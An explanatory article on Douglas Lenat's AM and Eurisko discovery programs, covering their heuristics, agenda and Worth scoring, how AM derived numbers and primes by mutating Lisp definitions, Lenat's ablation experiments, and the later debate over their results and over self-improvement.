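# AM and Eurisko: Lenat's Discovery Programs and Their Self-Modifying Heuristics

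## The two programs and the ideas they rest on

AM and Eurisko are computer programs that Douglas Lenat, an American researcher in artificial intelligence, built in the 1970s and early 1980s to make discoveries. While a typical AI program of the time searched for the solution to a stated problem, Lenat's programs started with a stock of elementary ideas and a large collection of rules of thumb, and searched for further ideas worth having. AM worked in elementary mathematics. Eurisko, whose name is Greek for "I discover", worked in mathematics and seven other fields, including the design of computer chips and of fleets for a war game. It could also apply its rules of thumb to one another, which sometimes produced new ones.

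Researchers call such a rule of thumb a heuristic. It has conditions and actions. When the conditions hold, the rule suggests, carries out or judges a step, though the step may fail. Two examples are "look at the extreme cases" and "if a test almost never comes out true, try a looser version of it".

### One discovery from each program

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes how the first program arrived at the prime numbers. AM started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and no numbers. By the time Lenat's printed example begins, it had constructed the natural numbers, multiplication, and an operation that lists the divisors of a number. One of its heuristics was to take any function whose results have an order and study the inputs that give extreme results. For divisors, this meant numbers with very few of them. AM found no number with zero divisors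 and only one number, 1, with a single divisor. It found 24 numbers with exactly two, including 13, and created a new concept to hold them. The person at the terminal then typed in the name "Primes".

While working on numbers, Eurisko multiplied quickly but took a long time over the inverse operation, finding every way to factor a given number. From a couple of such cases it produced the heuristic that if you will need the inverse of a function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, Lenat remarks that Eurisko would have run better if it had had this rule from the beginning. Unlike the primes, which are a mathematical concept, the rule is advice on how to do mathematics. It doesn't mention numbers, so a program could use it wherever functions have inverses.

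### Records and inheritance

Both programs keep their knowledge in records, called "units" in Eurisko. Anything with its own record is a concept, such as a set, an operation, a weapon in a war game or, in Eurisko, a heuristic. Each record has named fields, or slots (the thesis calls them "facets"). Lenat's sample record for the prime numbers has slots for definitions, examples (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), boundary cases, more general and more specific concepts, and conjectures. AM's records have about 25 kinds of slot, most of them blank at the start. AM works entirely by picking a slot and trying to fill or check it, and new concepts arise along the way.

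Slots also link the records to one another. Eurisko's unit for the union of two sets classifies union as a set operation and as an operation on two arguments. The units for those classes point upward to Operation, which points to Active (everything the program can carry out), which points to Anything. Through these links, a heuristic stored with Operation also applies to union, multiplication, and any operation the program later creates, which programmers call inheritance. The programmer need not attach the same rule to hundreds of records, and the search for relevant rules is short because the program looks only along the chain above the current concept. Lenat estimated the number of rules to consider as roughly the logarithm of the number in the system.

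Inheritance also meant that existing rules applied to every new concept as soon as AM created it. For example, the record for numbers with two divisors was a kind of Number, so AM could use a general rule for finding examples of it. The rule was to test each known example of the more general concept.

### Searching without a goal

Lenat described AM as a form of heuristic search. A chess program is a typical example of this kind of search. The rules of chess fix the legal moves in any position, and each move leads to a new position with its own legal moves, so there are soon too many positions for any computer to examine. Heuristics limit the search to the branches that look promising.

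AM has no counterpart to the rules of chess. The only steps that it considers are those that some heuristic proposes, and this reverses the usual effect of a heuristic. Take one away from a chess program and the program has more moves to examine; take one away from AM and it has fewer. AM also has no checkmate. It never reaches a solution and stops, and its sole measure of success is how interesting its current work is by the standards in its own rules. (It could in principle go on forever, which, Lenat noted, meant about two hours of processor time before the memory ran out.)

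The search space was still very large. A couple of hundred concepts with perhaps twenty blank slots each left about 4,000 slots to fill, at ten or twenty seconds of processor time apiece. Lenat estimated that at a typical moment only about six of the available steps would seem sensible to an observer, so AM's results depended almost entirely on the order in which it took the steps.

### The agenda and Worth

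To set that order, AM kept an agenda, a list of small tasks sorted by priority, such as "fill in examples of sets". Every task had at least one reason, each with a rating. Lenat's sample entry for the task about sets has three reasons: AM had no examples of sets yet (rated 100), an earlier task had failed for lack of such examples (100), and AM had recently worked on a related concept (200). If a second heuristic proposed a task already on the list, AM added the new reason to the others, and the task's priority could rise. AM then worked on the top task, within time and memory limits that also depended on its priority, and went back to the list.

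A single formula set the priority. It takes the square root of the sum of the squares of the reasons' ratings, so that ratings of 300 and 400 combine to 500. It then multiplies the result by a weighted sum of three numbers: 0.2 times the value of the kind of act (such as filling in or checking), 0.3 times the value of the slot, and 0.5 times the value of the concept. Lenat calls these values Worth, a number from 0 to 1000 that records the program's estimate of how valuable a concept is. Union had a Worth of 650 in Eurisko; the sample record for the primes has 800. Lenat set the starting values by hand, and the heuristics then raised or lowered them. The concept that became the primes had a Worth of 100 until AM found that the squares of its members seemed always to have three divisors. Its Worth then rose to 600.

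Lenat tested how much depended on this formula, whose weights were hand-picked, and reported that its exact form mattered little. He concluded that the program's sensible choices came from the reasons and their ratings, but these came from heuristics he had written.

### Programs that edit programs

Lenat wrote both programs in Lisp (short for "list processing"), which stores programs as lists, the same form it uses for data. A simplified test for prime numbers could be written as `(EQUAL (LENGTH (DIVISORS-OF N)) 2)`, which counts the divisors of N and returns true if there are two. Another Lisp program can treat this line as a list, replace its last item, 2, with 3, and run the result. The edited test returns true for the squares of primes, such as 4, 9, 25 and 49.

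A concept's characteristic function is a piece of code that returns true for exactly the things that fall under the concept. A mutation is a small change to such code, such as replacing a 2 with a 3. AM created many of its concepts by mutating and combining short characteristic functions, then looking for things that passed the new test. Most random changes to most programs break them, but AM's short mathematical definitions had a high hit rate, Lenat's term for how often a change yields something useful.

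AM's results got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts, and Lenat put this down to its lack of good heuristics for the new material. In 1976 the remedy seemed obvious to him. The program would treat heuristics as one more field and discover them as it had discovered numbers. "Time after time, the results were terrible," he wrote in 1983. Each heuristic then consisted of two large blocks of Lisp code, some over a page long, and mutation almost always ruined them. Eurisko came out of the attempt to fix this. Rob Allen, who summarised both systems in a 1984 network post, *EURISKO/AM review*, described the main structural change: AM attached its heuristics to the slots of other concepts, while Eurisko gave each heuristic its own record. A heuristic could then operate on other heuristics as it did on numbers or ships, and one that does so is called a metarule.

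### From the thesis to the archive

Lenat grew up in Philadelphia and in Wilmington, Delaware. *Doug Lenat*, a biographical chapter, traces his interest in AI to a course that John W. Carr III taught at the University of Pennsylvania in 1971. Lenat compared the young field to astronomy just after the invention of the telescope. He finished his thesis on AM at Stanford in July 1976. His committee included Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth.

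Accounts differ a little on where Eurisko began. Lenat dates the idea to 1976. The IT History Society says he started work on it that year at Carnegie-Mellon University, where he had begun to teach, before he returned to Stanford. The *New York Times* obituary, which Dignity Memorial reprints, says he developed it at Stanford in the late 1970s. The IT History Society's account fits better with what Lenat recalled, that in 1978, at Carnegie-Mellon, he, Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon began to condense AM's 243 heuristics into fifty for the new program.

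Fleets that Lenat and Eurisko had designed won the national tournament of the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron over the July 4 weekends of 1981 and 1982. Three long papers under the common title "The Nature of Heuristics" followed in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, one in 1982 and two in 1983. They argue that heuristics deserve a science of their own, which Lenat named Heuretics. In the second, Lenat (1983) sets out a model of how people or programs form theories from experience. The third describes Eurisko itself. In 1984 the same journal printed a critique of AM by G. D. Ritchie and F. K. Hanna alongside "Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work" by Lenat and John Seely Brown.

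That year Lenat also moved to Austin, Texas, as chief scientist of a research consortium of technology companies, and began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, rule by rule. The project became a company, Cycorp, in 1994, and Lenat worked on Cyc until he died on 31 August 2023, at 72. He had never released Eurisko's code. In November 2023 a programmer with the user name White_Flame found it, together with AM's, among Lenat's files in an archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory, and wrote about the discovery in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Until then, people who wanted to know what Eurisko had done depended almost entirely on Lenat's own papers.

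### What people still argue about

The first dispute is over what the programs did. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM met with surprise and controversy because it seemed to show that very simple methods could soon produce super-intelligent machines, but that no series of automated mathematicians followed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM's behaviour a success but its methodology a failure, since nobody had run the follow-up studies that would explain why it worked and why it stopped. Part of the trouble is the language. "AM discovered prime numbers" is true in some sense, but the program counted two divisors for each number in a class, a rule marked the class for further study, and a person recognised it as the primes.

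Lenat also contributed to the programs' results. He maintained that AM made its discoveries by itself while a human watched, and that he had thought it unfair to include any heuristic that could help in only one situation. He had also written all of AM's starting concepts and heuristics, and he touched up the wording of the example he printed. He played a larger part in Eurisko's results and was open about it. Most mornings during the fleet work, he went through the night's output, deleted heuristics he judged bad and rewarded the ones he liked. The journalist George Johnson wrote that Eurisko had found its design principles itself, "with some help from its inventor". Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40.

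The last question has drawn most of the later interest. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes Eurisko as one of the first recursively self-improving systems, meaning systems whose improvements to themselves make them better at making further improvements. Eurisko did write heuristics, including some about how to write heuristics. But Lenat also reports that the program introduced bugs whenever it changed the code that controlled its own operation. A convincing case for recursive self-improvement would need to show that the hit rate rose because of heuristics the program had found earlier. Lenat does report a rise in the hit rate for new heuristics, and he attributes it to shorter code in the heuristics' slots. Over several years, the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3 as he, and later Eurisko too, defined more and more kinds of slot to divide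 the code among.

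## How AM built new mathematical concepts

Some of AM's 115 starting concepts were kinds of object: sets, lists, ordered pairs, and bags, which are unordered collections that can hold the same item more than once. Others were operations on these objects, such as inserting an item or forming a union. A few took other operations as input. Invert reverses an operation, Compose runs one operation on the result of another, and Coalesce gives the same input twice to an operation that takes two. For example, Coalesce turns addition into doubling, though AM did not start with addition. Lenat gave the program no notion of proof. In *Results* (1976), the chapter of his thesis on AM's runs, he wrote that a starting concept was about two typed pages long, with about eight slots filled.

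Each of AM's roughly 250 heuristics was attached to a concept, about half of them near the top of the hierarchy. Any-concept had 121, Active had 24, Coalesce had 7 and set insertion had none. As AM climbed the hierarchy from a concept, it collected only the heuristics that applied to the slot it was working on. For example, to check the possible inputs and outputs of an operation that inserts an item and then deletes it, AM would look for heuristics in the matching slot of Compose, because the operation is a composition, and then further up. A typical climb took about four steps and found about 35 heuristics of the kind the task needed.

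### What a heuristic could do

*Traces of AM in Action* (1976), an appendix to Lenat's thesis, summarizes a good run task by task. AM's top task was to find examples of Compose, but it failed because it had no examples of any operation to compose. It turned to set union and failed again because it had no sets. That put "fill in examples of sets" at the top of the agenda.

AM's definition of a set was recursive, meaning that it defined a larger set in terms of a smaller one and stopped at the empty set. One heuristic extracted that stopping case, which gave AM its first set. Another heuristic was to run any operation that produces sets, such as set insertion, so AM inserted random objects from its memory into the empty set. After about 20 seconds of processor time, it had about 30 sets.

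Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, lists three effects a heuristic could have, including filling a slot and creating a concept. One rule for creating concepts begins "If some (but not most) examples of X are also examples of Y", and then defines a new concept that covers the overlap. In Lenat's example, X is the primes and Y is the numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way.

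Finally, a heuristic could propose a task. If AM found very few examples of X, a heuristic added "generalize the concept X" to the agenda, with the reason that a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. Lenat required each heuristic to supply the reasons for the tasks it proposed.

### How AM scored interest

Under AM's priority formula, each extra reason for a task added less than its full rating. Another reason rated 200 would raise the combined rating of Lenat's sample task about sets only from about 245 to about 316. Tasks similar to the previous one got a bonus reason, "focus of attention", which kept AM on a subject for a while. The formula did not adjust for reasons that amounted to the same thing. In the printed run, AM's reasons for choosing one task included both that it had just been working on the inputs of a certain operation and that it had recently been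 working on them, and it counted these separately.

AM's heuristics rated interest in several ways. Some used features that Lenat had written into the Interest slots. Under the Interest slot for structures, a collection is interesting if every pair of its members satisfies the same rarely true test. AM had found examples of sets so easily that a heuristic proposed a narrower kind of set, and AM built one by adding this feature to the definition. At this point it had only three tests: one that was always true, one that was always false, and equality. Only equality was nontrivial, so the new concept covered sets whose members are all equal to one another, which are the sets with a single member. This result slightly raised the Worth of equality.

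Other heuristics counted successes and failures. If a test failed about ten times as often as it succeeded, AM considered loosening it. If examples were very easy to find, AM tried a narrower concept. AM raised the Worth of concepts with a moderate supply of examples. It also raised the Worth of a concept it had reached by two separate routes, once it found that both definitions gave the same results.

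AM also kept a minimum priority for tasks. In the unedited transcript that Lenat printed, the minimum started at 500. No task reached it, so AM cut the minimum by a third and gathered suggestions from all its concepts. After each success it raised the minimum slightly. When no task reached the minimum, AM could print that it was bored, which meant only that its top task had a low rating and its recent results were meagre. Lenat asked readers to forgive the anthropomorphism.

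### From equality to numbers

The printed run reached one of these low points after about forty tasks, mostly routine collection of examples. One of the suggestions that followed was to find examples of Equal, the test for whether two structures are identical. AM tried random pairs of the hundred or so structures in its memory. It normally stopped after 26 examples or 151 failures. Here it reached 151 failures with two successes, and a heuristic proposed generalising Equal.

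Lenat prints the definition of Equal in a mixture of Lisp and English. In plain Lisp it comes to this:

```
EQUAL:
(LAMBDA (X Y)
  (COND ((EQ X Y) T)
        ((OR (ATOM X) (ATOM Y)) NIL)
        (T (AND (EQUAL (CAR X) (CAR Y))
                (EQUAL (CDR X) (CDR Y))))))
```

COND goes through its lines in order and uses the first one whose condition holds. The first line returns true (T) if X and Y are the same symbol or are both empty. The next returns false (NIL) if only one of them is a non-empty list. Otherwise the function splits each list into its first item, the CAR, and the rest of the list, the CDR. The lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rests are equal, which the function checks by calling itself.

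One heuristic tried to loosen the stopping conditions. It produced only tests that were always true or no different from Equal. Another looked at the recursive part. If that part consisted of several conditions joined by AND, the heuristic removed one of them, after checking that the function would still call itself. Removing the comparison of first items gave a new concept:

```
EQUAL-EXCEPT-CARS:
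(LAMBDA (X Y)
  (COND ((EQ X Y) T)
        ((OR (ATOM X) (ATOM Y)) NIL)
        (T (EQUAL-EXCEPT-CARS (CDR X) (CDR Y)))))
```

Given the lists (A B) and (C D), Equal compares A with C and returns false. AM's new function skips that comparison, moves on to (B) and (D), then to two empty lists, and returns true. If one list runs out before the other, it returns false. It therefore tests whether two lists have the same length, although neither the heuristic nor the original definition refers to length. The user renamed it Same-size.

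The same heuristic also removed the other condition, leaving a test that compared only the first items. Knuth pointed out to Lenat that this version could also have led to numbers, since on nested lists it in effect counts opening brackets. But nearly all of AM's lists were flat, and for those the test only checked whether two lists began with the same item. In another variant, AM replaced the AND with an OR, which produced a test that Lenat called bizarre.

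Same-size succeeded on about one random pair in ten, against about one in a hundred for Equal, and AM's heuristics favoured tests that, like Same-size, succeeded neither too rarely nor too often. The heuristics then proposed applying Canonize, another starting concept, to the two tests. Given two tests, Canonize looks for a function f that converts every structure to a standard form, so that two structures pass the looser test exactly when their standard forms pass the stricter one. In this case, x and y had to be the same size exactly when f(x) and f(y) were equal.

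AM built f from experiments. It converted some structures from one type to another and found that this made no difference to Same-size, so a single standard type would do. Changing the order of the items made no difference either, which left sets and bags as candidates. Adding repeated items did matter, which ruled out sets. A note on the new definition recorded that it no longer examined first items. AM tested this and found that it could replace every item with the same symbol, T. The finished function was:

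```
f(R) = Replace-each-element-by-T (Convert-to-bag (R))
```

One function AM built turns any three-item collection into (T T T). The user renamed this function Size and the collection of all bags made up only of Ts Numbers.

AM got from equality to numbers mostly through general operations on definitions that made no reference to arithmetic. The route also depended on Lenat's choices to define Equal recursively with two separable conditions and to supply both the rule that separated them and the Canonize operation. The user's naming had an effect too, since one of AM's listed reasons for applying Canonize to Same-size was that the user had just renamed it.

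### Arithmetic

Once AM had Numbers, a narrower kind of bag, a heuristic suggested restricting the bag operations to Numbers. Union then became addition: the union of (T T T) and (T T) is (T T T T T), or 3 + 2 = 5. Intersection gave the smaller of two numbers, and difference gave subtraction, except that taking a larger number from a smaller one gave zero. AM collected the pairs whose difference was zero, which amounts to the relation "less than or equal to". Inserting an arbitrary object into a number usually doesn't give a number, so AM lowered the Worth of that operation and never returned to it. To make the output easier to follow, Lenat turned on a function that printed the bags of T's as ordinary numerals.

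AM derived multiplication from an operation that takes two bags, replaces each item of the first with a copy of the second, and combines their items into one bag. For 2 × 3, AM would start from (T T) and (T T T), form ((T T T) (T T T)), and end with (T T T T T T). In the same run, it reached multiplication again by composing two simpler operations, and once more as repeated addition. Each time, AM compared the results, merged the concepts, and raised the Worth of the combined one, until multiplication's Worth was far above that of any other concept. As a result, AM worked on multiplication for most of the rest of the run.

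AM also composed addition with itself in two ways, as (x + y) + z and x + (y + z). The results always matched, so it concluded that addition can take a bag of numbers at once, in any grouping. It found the same for multiplication. As a result, when AM applied Invert to multiplication, the inverse returned every bag of numbers greater than 1 whose product is a given number. For 12 these are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3).

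### Divisors and primes

A heuristic then proposed composing this factoring operation with a generalised union, since the output of the first fitted the input of the second. The composition pools the factors into one set, and the user named it Divisors. Pooling the bags for 12 gives 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 but not 1, since the factorings leave 1 out. A prime would therefore have one divisor, yet AM counts two in the rest of the run. The user supplied a faster procedure for Divisors before AM began counting, and perhaps that procedure included 1, but Lenat doesn't discuss this.

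AM sorted numbers by whether they had zero, one, two or three divisors. In one run it found about 19 numbers with two divisors in about 170 tries, which its heuristics rated a good proportion. It then checked those numbers for a pattern and found none. Lenat called this moment heart-stopping because AM had found the primes and was about to drop them.

AM returned to numbers with two divisors by studying numbers with three. All of its examples of the latter were perfect squares, a concept it had defined after inverting squaring. Following a heuristic, AM took their square roots and found that every root had two divisors. It conjectured that the square root of a number with three divisors always has two, and raised the Worth of all the concepts involved. The user then named the numbers with two divisors Primes. A few tasks later, AM squared the primes, found that each square had three divisors,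 and conjectured that a number is prime exactly when its square has three divisors.

### Conjectures without proofs

AM's conjectures were patterns in the examples it had computed, and several are well-known theorems. It conjectured that a set is never a member of itself, that x + x equals 2x, and that the product of even numbers is even. It also found that intersection distributes over union. Lenat had first given AM "intuition" functions, including one that represented sets as Venn diagrams, but decided they gave it an unfair advantage in finding this law. Without them, AM still found the law by comparing results.

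AM arrived at the unique factorisation theorem, that every number is the product of primes in exactly one way, by restricting the factoring operation to bags of primes and finding exactly one such bag for each number it tried. The operation that splits a number into a sum led by a similar route to what the user named Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture recorded in the printed trace is only that each even number has at least one bag of primes that adds up to it. A bag can be any size, so any even number qualifies as a sum of 2s. Lenat refers to sums of two primes in a comment on a later task, so AM may have been using pairs, but this isn't clear from the trace.

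AM never tried to prove its conjectures, and at least one was false. It looked at bags of numbers whose product is a perfect square, and all the numbers in them seemed to be perfect squares too. The bag (2 2 3 3) is a counterexample, since its product is 36. AM merged the two concepts and never detected the mistake. Lenat remarked that the mistake did no harm.

### The run in figures

AM ran in Interlisp, a version of Lisp, on a PDP-10 computer at SUMEX, a Stanford computing facility. The machine had 256k words of main memory, of which Interlisp took 140k. A typical run carried out about 200 tasks and ended when memory ran out. AM allowed about 30 seconds of processor time for each task and used about 18, so a run took about an hour of processor time, or two hours by the clock.

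By then AM had 300 concepts, 185 more than the 115 it started with. In *Results*, Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were "winners", 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. So on his own assessment, about one new concept in seven was a success and two-thirds were at least acceptable. In his 1979 article, he wrote that AM defined about three hundred new concepts, half of them well known in mathematics, but that total seems to include the starting concepts. The thesis figures are more detailed and add up, so they are more reliable.

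Lenat selected the run he printed, calling it perhaps the best overall. He said it took place in two stages because of space problems, and in the appendix he said he had joined a couple of very good runs together. The printed run left out AM's few very best discoveries, which came in other runs.

Lenat wrote that AM received no help from the user in this run. But in the same trace, the user named concepts and supplied procedures for square roots, factoring and divisors when AM's own were too slow. Lenat argued that the user only gave AM faster ways to do things it could already do. Critics later disputed how much this help had contributed.

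### What Lenat's experiments showed

Lenat ran AM with parts changed or removed. In one experiment, he replaced the Worth values of the starting concepts, which ranged from 100 to 600, with their average, 200. AM made much the same major discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long. Many of the Worth values returned to roughly where they had been in the original run. When he kept every Worth fixed at 200, including those of new concepts, the slowdown grew during the run to about a factor of five.

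Task order affected AM's speed less than one might expect. When AM picked at random from its top 20 tasks, its major discoveries took about three times as much processor time. When it alternated between the top task and a random one, its rate of discovery fell by less than half. Lenat still found both versions annoying to watch, because AM would abandon a good line of work and pick it up again a dozen tasks later. Progress slowed by at least a factor of a hundred only when he combined random choice from the whole agenda with no minimum priority and equal starting Worths.

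Lenat expected little change when he made a task's priority depend only on the number of reasons for it. Instead, tasks with several poor reasons rose to the top, and AM stopped checking its examples altogether. So the formula had to take the ratings of the reasons into account, though its exact form wasn't critical.

Deleting equality from AM's starting concepts was the most damaging small change. AM never rediscovered it and never found numbers. Instead, it produced many dull results about varieties of sets and lists. Adding the Cartesian product, which forms all pairs from two sets, helped AM. It then found multiplication by that route first and rated it even higher than usual. Lenat concluded that AM was "minimally competent" and perhaps more specialised than he had expected. These results are evidence against the view that general rules can find mathematics from any starting point.

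Lenat also tested AM in plane geometry. In about two days he added concepts such as point, line, angle and triangle, along with tests for equality, but no new heuristics. AM derived congruence and similarity of triangles. It also kept returning to a relation that Lenat named "timberline", which holds when two triangles share an angle and the sides opposite it are parallel. This is the best evidence that the heuristics weren't tied to sets and numbers, though it was a single trial in a field close to AM's original one. Lenat added that AM, without diagrams, could not limit itself to plausible conjectures about geometry.

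### Where AM stopped

By Lenat's account, AM found nothing new to mathematics on its own. The main discovery he credited it with motivating was about numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12 and 24. AM proposed these numbers as the opposite extreme to the primes, and Lenat worked out the theory himself. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied the same numbers decades earlier.

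AM also missed some elementary concepts. It never defined remainders, and it reached the greatest common divisor only with guidance. It produced exponentiation as repeated multiplication but found no pattern in the examples and stopped exploring it. If the user told AM that the operation was interesting, it soon found that raising a number to the power 2 is the same as squaring it. AM isolated the numbers that have no whole-number square root but did not come close to discovering fractions.

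AM found that all primes have 2 divisors, all squares of primes have 3, and all fourth powers of primes have 5. It conjectured that each further squaring would also produce numbers that all have the same number of divisors, but it could not predict what the next number would be. None of its heuristics dealt with numbers, so it had no method for extending a sequence.

AM's definitions also grew longer. Late in the run, AM composed Compose with itself, which let it chain three operations at a time. Most of the results were useless, and one was a composition of Compose-with-Compose with itself, three deep. Lenat compared the process to throwing hooked atoms into the air and hoping three would collide. He wrote that a little guidance is enough to find good pairs, but with three the number of combinations is overwhelming. AM had reached numbers by deleting one condition from a definition a few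 lines long. In 1984, Lenat and Brown connected AM's early success to how short those first definitions were.

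## Why changing Lisp code produced mathematics: Lenat and Brown's explanation

When Lenat finished his thesis in 1976, he thought AM had become less productive because its heuristics suited sets and lists, and it had no way to find new ones for numbers or whatever came after them. By 1983 he thought the heuristics mattered less than Lisp, the language of AM's definitions. He explained this in his paper on Eurisko and, with John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, at a conference that year and in a journal article the next. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown call the role of representation in forming theories "crucial and unique".

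### Searching among short programs

Although an AM concept had many slots, its definition was a single piece of Lisp code, the characteristic function. To generalise a concept, AM typically edited that code. It then made a record for whatever the new code happened to describe and looked for examples. Its heuristics could evaluate whether the concept was worth keeping only after these steps. Lenat concluded that AM had been exploring the space of small Lisp predicates (functions that return true or false), which made its success look to him "more like a fluke".

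His example is the concept SetOfSets, whose definition looks roughly like this:

```
SET-OF-SETS:
(LAMBDA (S)
  (AND (APPLY* (DEFN SET) S)
       (EVERY S (DEFN SET))))
```

The expression (DEFN SET) fetches the definition of a set, itself a predicate. The first condition applies that predicate to S, and the second applies it to every member of S. Asked to generalise the concept, AM could replace SET with LIST:

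```
(LAMBDA (S)
  (AND (APPLY* (DEFN LIST) S)
       (EVERY S (DEFN LIST))))
```

This function returns true for lists whose members are all lists. AM would treat it as the characteristic function of a concept similar to SetOfSets but a little more general, and would set up a record for that concept.

Edits of this kind rarely fail, even though the program doesn't need to know what a set is to make them. SET occurs in two places, and AM started with at least four kinds of structure to put there: sets, lists, bags and ordered pairs. The sixteen resulting predicates are all meaningful. One describes sets of ordered pairs, which mathematicians call relations. Deleting a condition also leaves a meaningful predicate. Without the second condition, the function is the ordinary test for a set, and without the first, any collection of sets passes it.

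Lenat gave part of the credit to the people behind Lisp. Lisp's notation for functions comes from the logician Alonzo Church, and John McCarthy, who designed the language, built it on mathematical foundations. As a result, many common mathematical functions take only a line or two of Lisp. AM could discover numbers partly because a single deletion turns the test for equality into a test for equal length.

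Lenat called brevity a key attribute in any search that ignores meaning. The number of possible expressions grows exponentially with length. If a language offers ten choices at each position, there are 100,000 expressions five symbols long and ten billion expressions ten symbols long. Only some of these would be legal Lisp, but the number of legal ones grows in much the same way. A program that edits code without understanding it therefore has a fair chance of finding a useful concept if its expression is short, and almost no chance if it is long.

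### When the definitions grew

As AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the operations that had worked well began to succeed less often. A single substitution changes the whole idea of a short definition like SetOfSets, but in half a page of code it is more likely to alter an obscure detail or break a step that other steps depend on. Lenat's 1983 paper gives no counts of successes by definition length, so his own account is the only evidence we have for the decline.

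He listed four things that could have helped AM, any one of which might have been enough:

- new operations for combining and changing code, which he thought would never turn up often;
- new heuristics to steer the existing operations, so that AM would no longer have to rely on lucky edits;
- a different set of slots, or different programming primitives from Lisp's, so that definitions would be short again;
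- a good interface to a human expert, who would work alongside the program.

In 1976 Lenat had chosen new heuristics as the remedy, and Eurisko began as an attempt to get them. By 1983 he thought the most powerful and plausible remedies were new slots and a human partner. But he had since chosen fields for Eurisko, such as fleet design for the Traveller game and three-dimensional chips, in which he thought nobody was an expert yet, so a human partner was less useful. That left new slots, an option he says he did not consider until 1979.

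### Why the heuristics failed on one another

The plan in 1976 was to apply AM's heuristics to one another. In April 1977, Lenat (1977) wrote in a note to colleagues that he was finalising the design of AM's successor. For several years after that, the resulting new rules were almost always useless, and often worse than useless.

The trouble lay in the IF and THEN parts of each heuristic. For example, one heuristic was that if a test almost never comes out true, the program should try a looser version of it. That rule takes one line in English, but in code the IF part might have to check that the current concept is a test, that the program has tried it at least once, and that successes divided by trials fall below some limit. The THEN part might create a new record, copy some slots into it, edit the definition, propose a task with a reason, and print a message.

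A heuristic might generalise this rule by dropping one condition, the same edit that turned Equal into a test for length. If it drops the condition that the test has been tried at least once, the next line can divide by zero. Lisp checks the conditions of an AND in order and stops at the first that fails, so programmers often use an early condition to protect a later one. Eurisko later ran into errors of this sort when it removed conditions from Lisp functions. Replacing one name with another is also risky, because one line of the THEN part might create a record of one kind while a later, unchanged line fills it in as another. A sensible variant would need several matching changes at once, but each of the program's operations made only one.

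Lenat describes this as a mismatch of granularity. The operations worked well on pieces of code about two lines long, but the heuristics came in pieces of about a page. He saw no point in changing the operations, since composing, weakening and the like are nearly the same in every field, so the representation had to change until each slot held about two lines. This led him to consider a suitable representation more important than discovering new heuristics, which had been the whole purpose of the project.

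It also explains Lenat's earlier diagnosis. AM had started with definitions that already fitted its operations, so the only problem he could see was the lack of heuristics. He had assumed that heuristics could be treated like mathematical concepts, but eventually decided that heuristics resembled most other subjects and that mathematics was the special case. He acknowledged that Saul Amarel, a computer scientist, had predicted both the problem and its solution remarkably well. Amarel's 1968 paper had shown how much easier a river-crossing puzzle becomes with each better description.

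Lenat changed his mind gradually. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), he still held that new fields call for new heuristics, which a program could find with the help of its old ones, but he was already asking how intertwined heuristics are with the representation of knowledge. By 1983 representation concerned him as much as new heuristics did. Most researchers blamed the difficulty of getting knowledge into large AI programs on poor tools for entering it. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Doug Lenat*, Lenat and Brown write that finding a suitable representation as a program goes along is just as serious an obstacle, especially for programs that form theories.

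### Form and content

If AM only edited code, in what sense were its concepts about mathematics? Lenat and Brown write that their findings lead one to ask "where the meaning really resides" in such concepts, and they connect this question with the relationship between form and content. The form of an AM concept is its Lisp code, and the content is what the code is about.

Same-size is a good test of this, since its code compares lengths without mentioning length. Part of that content came from the Lisp system, which determines what the code does, and part from Lenat, who had written Equal in a form that still worked after one of its comparisons was removed. AM also had some access to content, because it ran the code on examples and counted how often it returned true. Its later decisions depended heavily on such counts.

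Lenat, as AM's user, also contributed to its results. Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who rebuilt much of AM, points out that in the step that produced numbers, AM had made a collection of particular tokens, the bags of Ts. It had no concept of the class of all collections with three members, which (T T T) could represent. Lenat made that connection when he named the tokens Numbers.

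Even so, the arithmetic did not come entirely from the reader's interpretation. Joining two bags of Ts gives the right total whatever the bags are called, and AM's conjectures about addition and multiplication were also correct regardless of the name. But the code did not link those bags to the use of numbers to count things.

Lenat also conceded that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because AM already had bags, which he called the natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic functions. In a mature field, people have spent a long time finding notation that makes the facts easy to state, so a program that starts with that notation benefits from much of their work.

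### Testing the explanation

Lenat's 1983 paper lists eight conclusions about automated discovery, several of them about what makes a field suitable for it. For instance, the field should be little explored, and the program needs a way to run experiments in it. Lenat used the list to explain why AM and Eurisko had succeeded or failed, but admitted that this was circular, since he had drawn the list from those same results. He wrote that only more work with Eurisko, both in new fields and in greater depth in its existing ones, could test these claims.

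The most circular item on the list is that the program's language must be natural for its subject. If the only sign of a natural language is that edits to it often give useful results, then naturalness can't explain the hit rate. The claim about brevity avoids this problem because anyone can count lines of code. A simple test would be to rewrite AM's starting definitions in a longer but equivalent form, leave the heuristics alone, and see whether the hit rate falls. The experiments in Lenat's thesis varied the Worths, the agenda and the starting concepts, but he reported none of this kind.

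Eurisko provides some evidence. Its hit rate for new heuristics recovered as the code in each slot shrank, but this took years, during which Lenat also changed the heuristics and the control structure. Eurisko's attempts to edit Lisp functions, including some of its own, are more useful evidence. They succeeded only with functions that had their own units, with the code spread over many slots. Random changes to large undivided programs mostly produced errors. The program and its operations were the same in both cases, which suggests that the representation made the difference. This doesn't show that shorter code was the reason, because each slot also specified what the code was for, what form it would take and roughly how long it should run. Lenat attributed the success to this foreknowledge.

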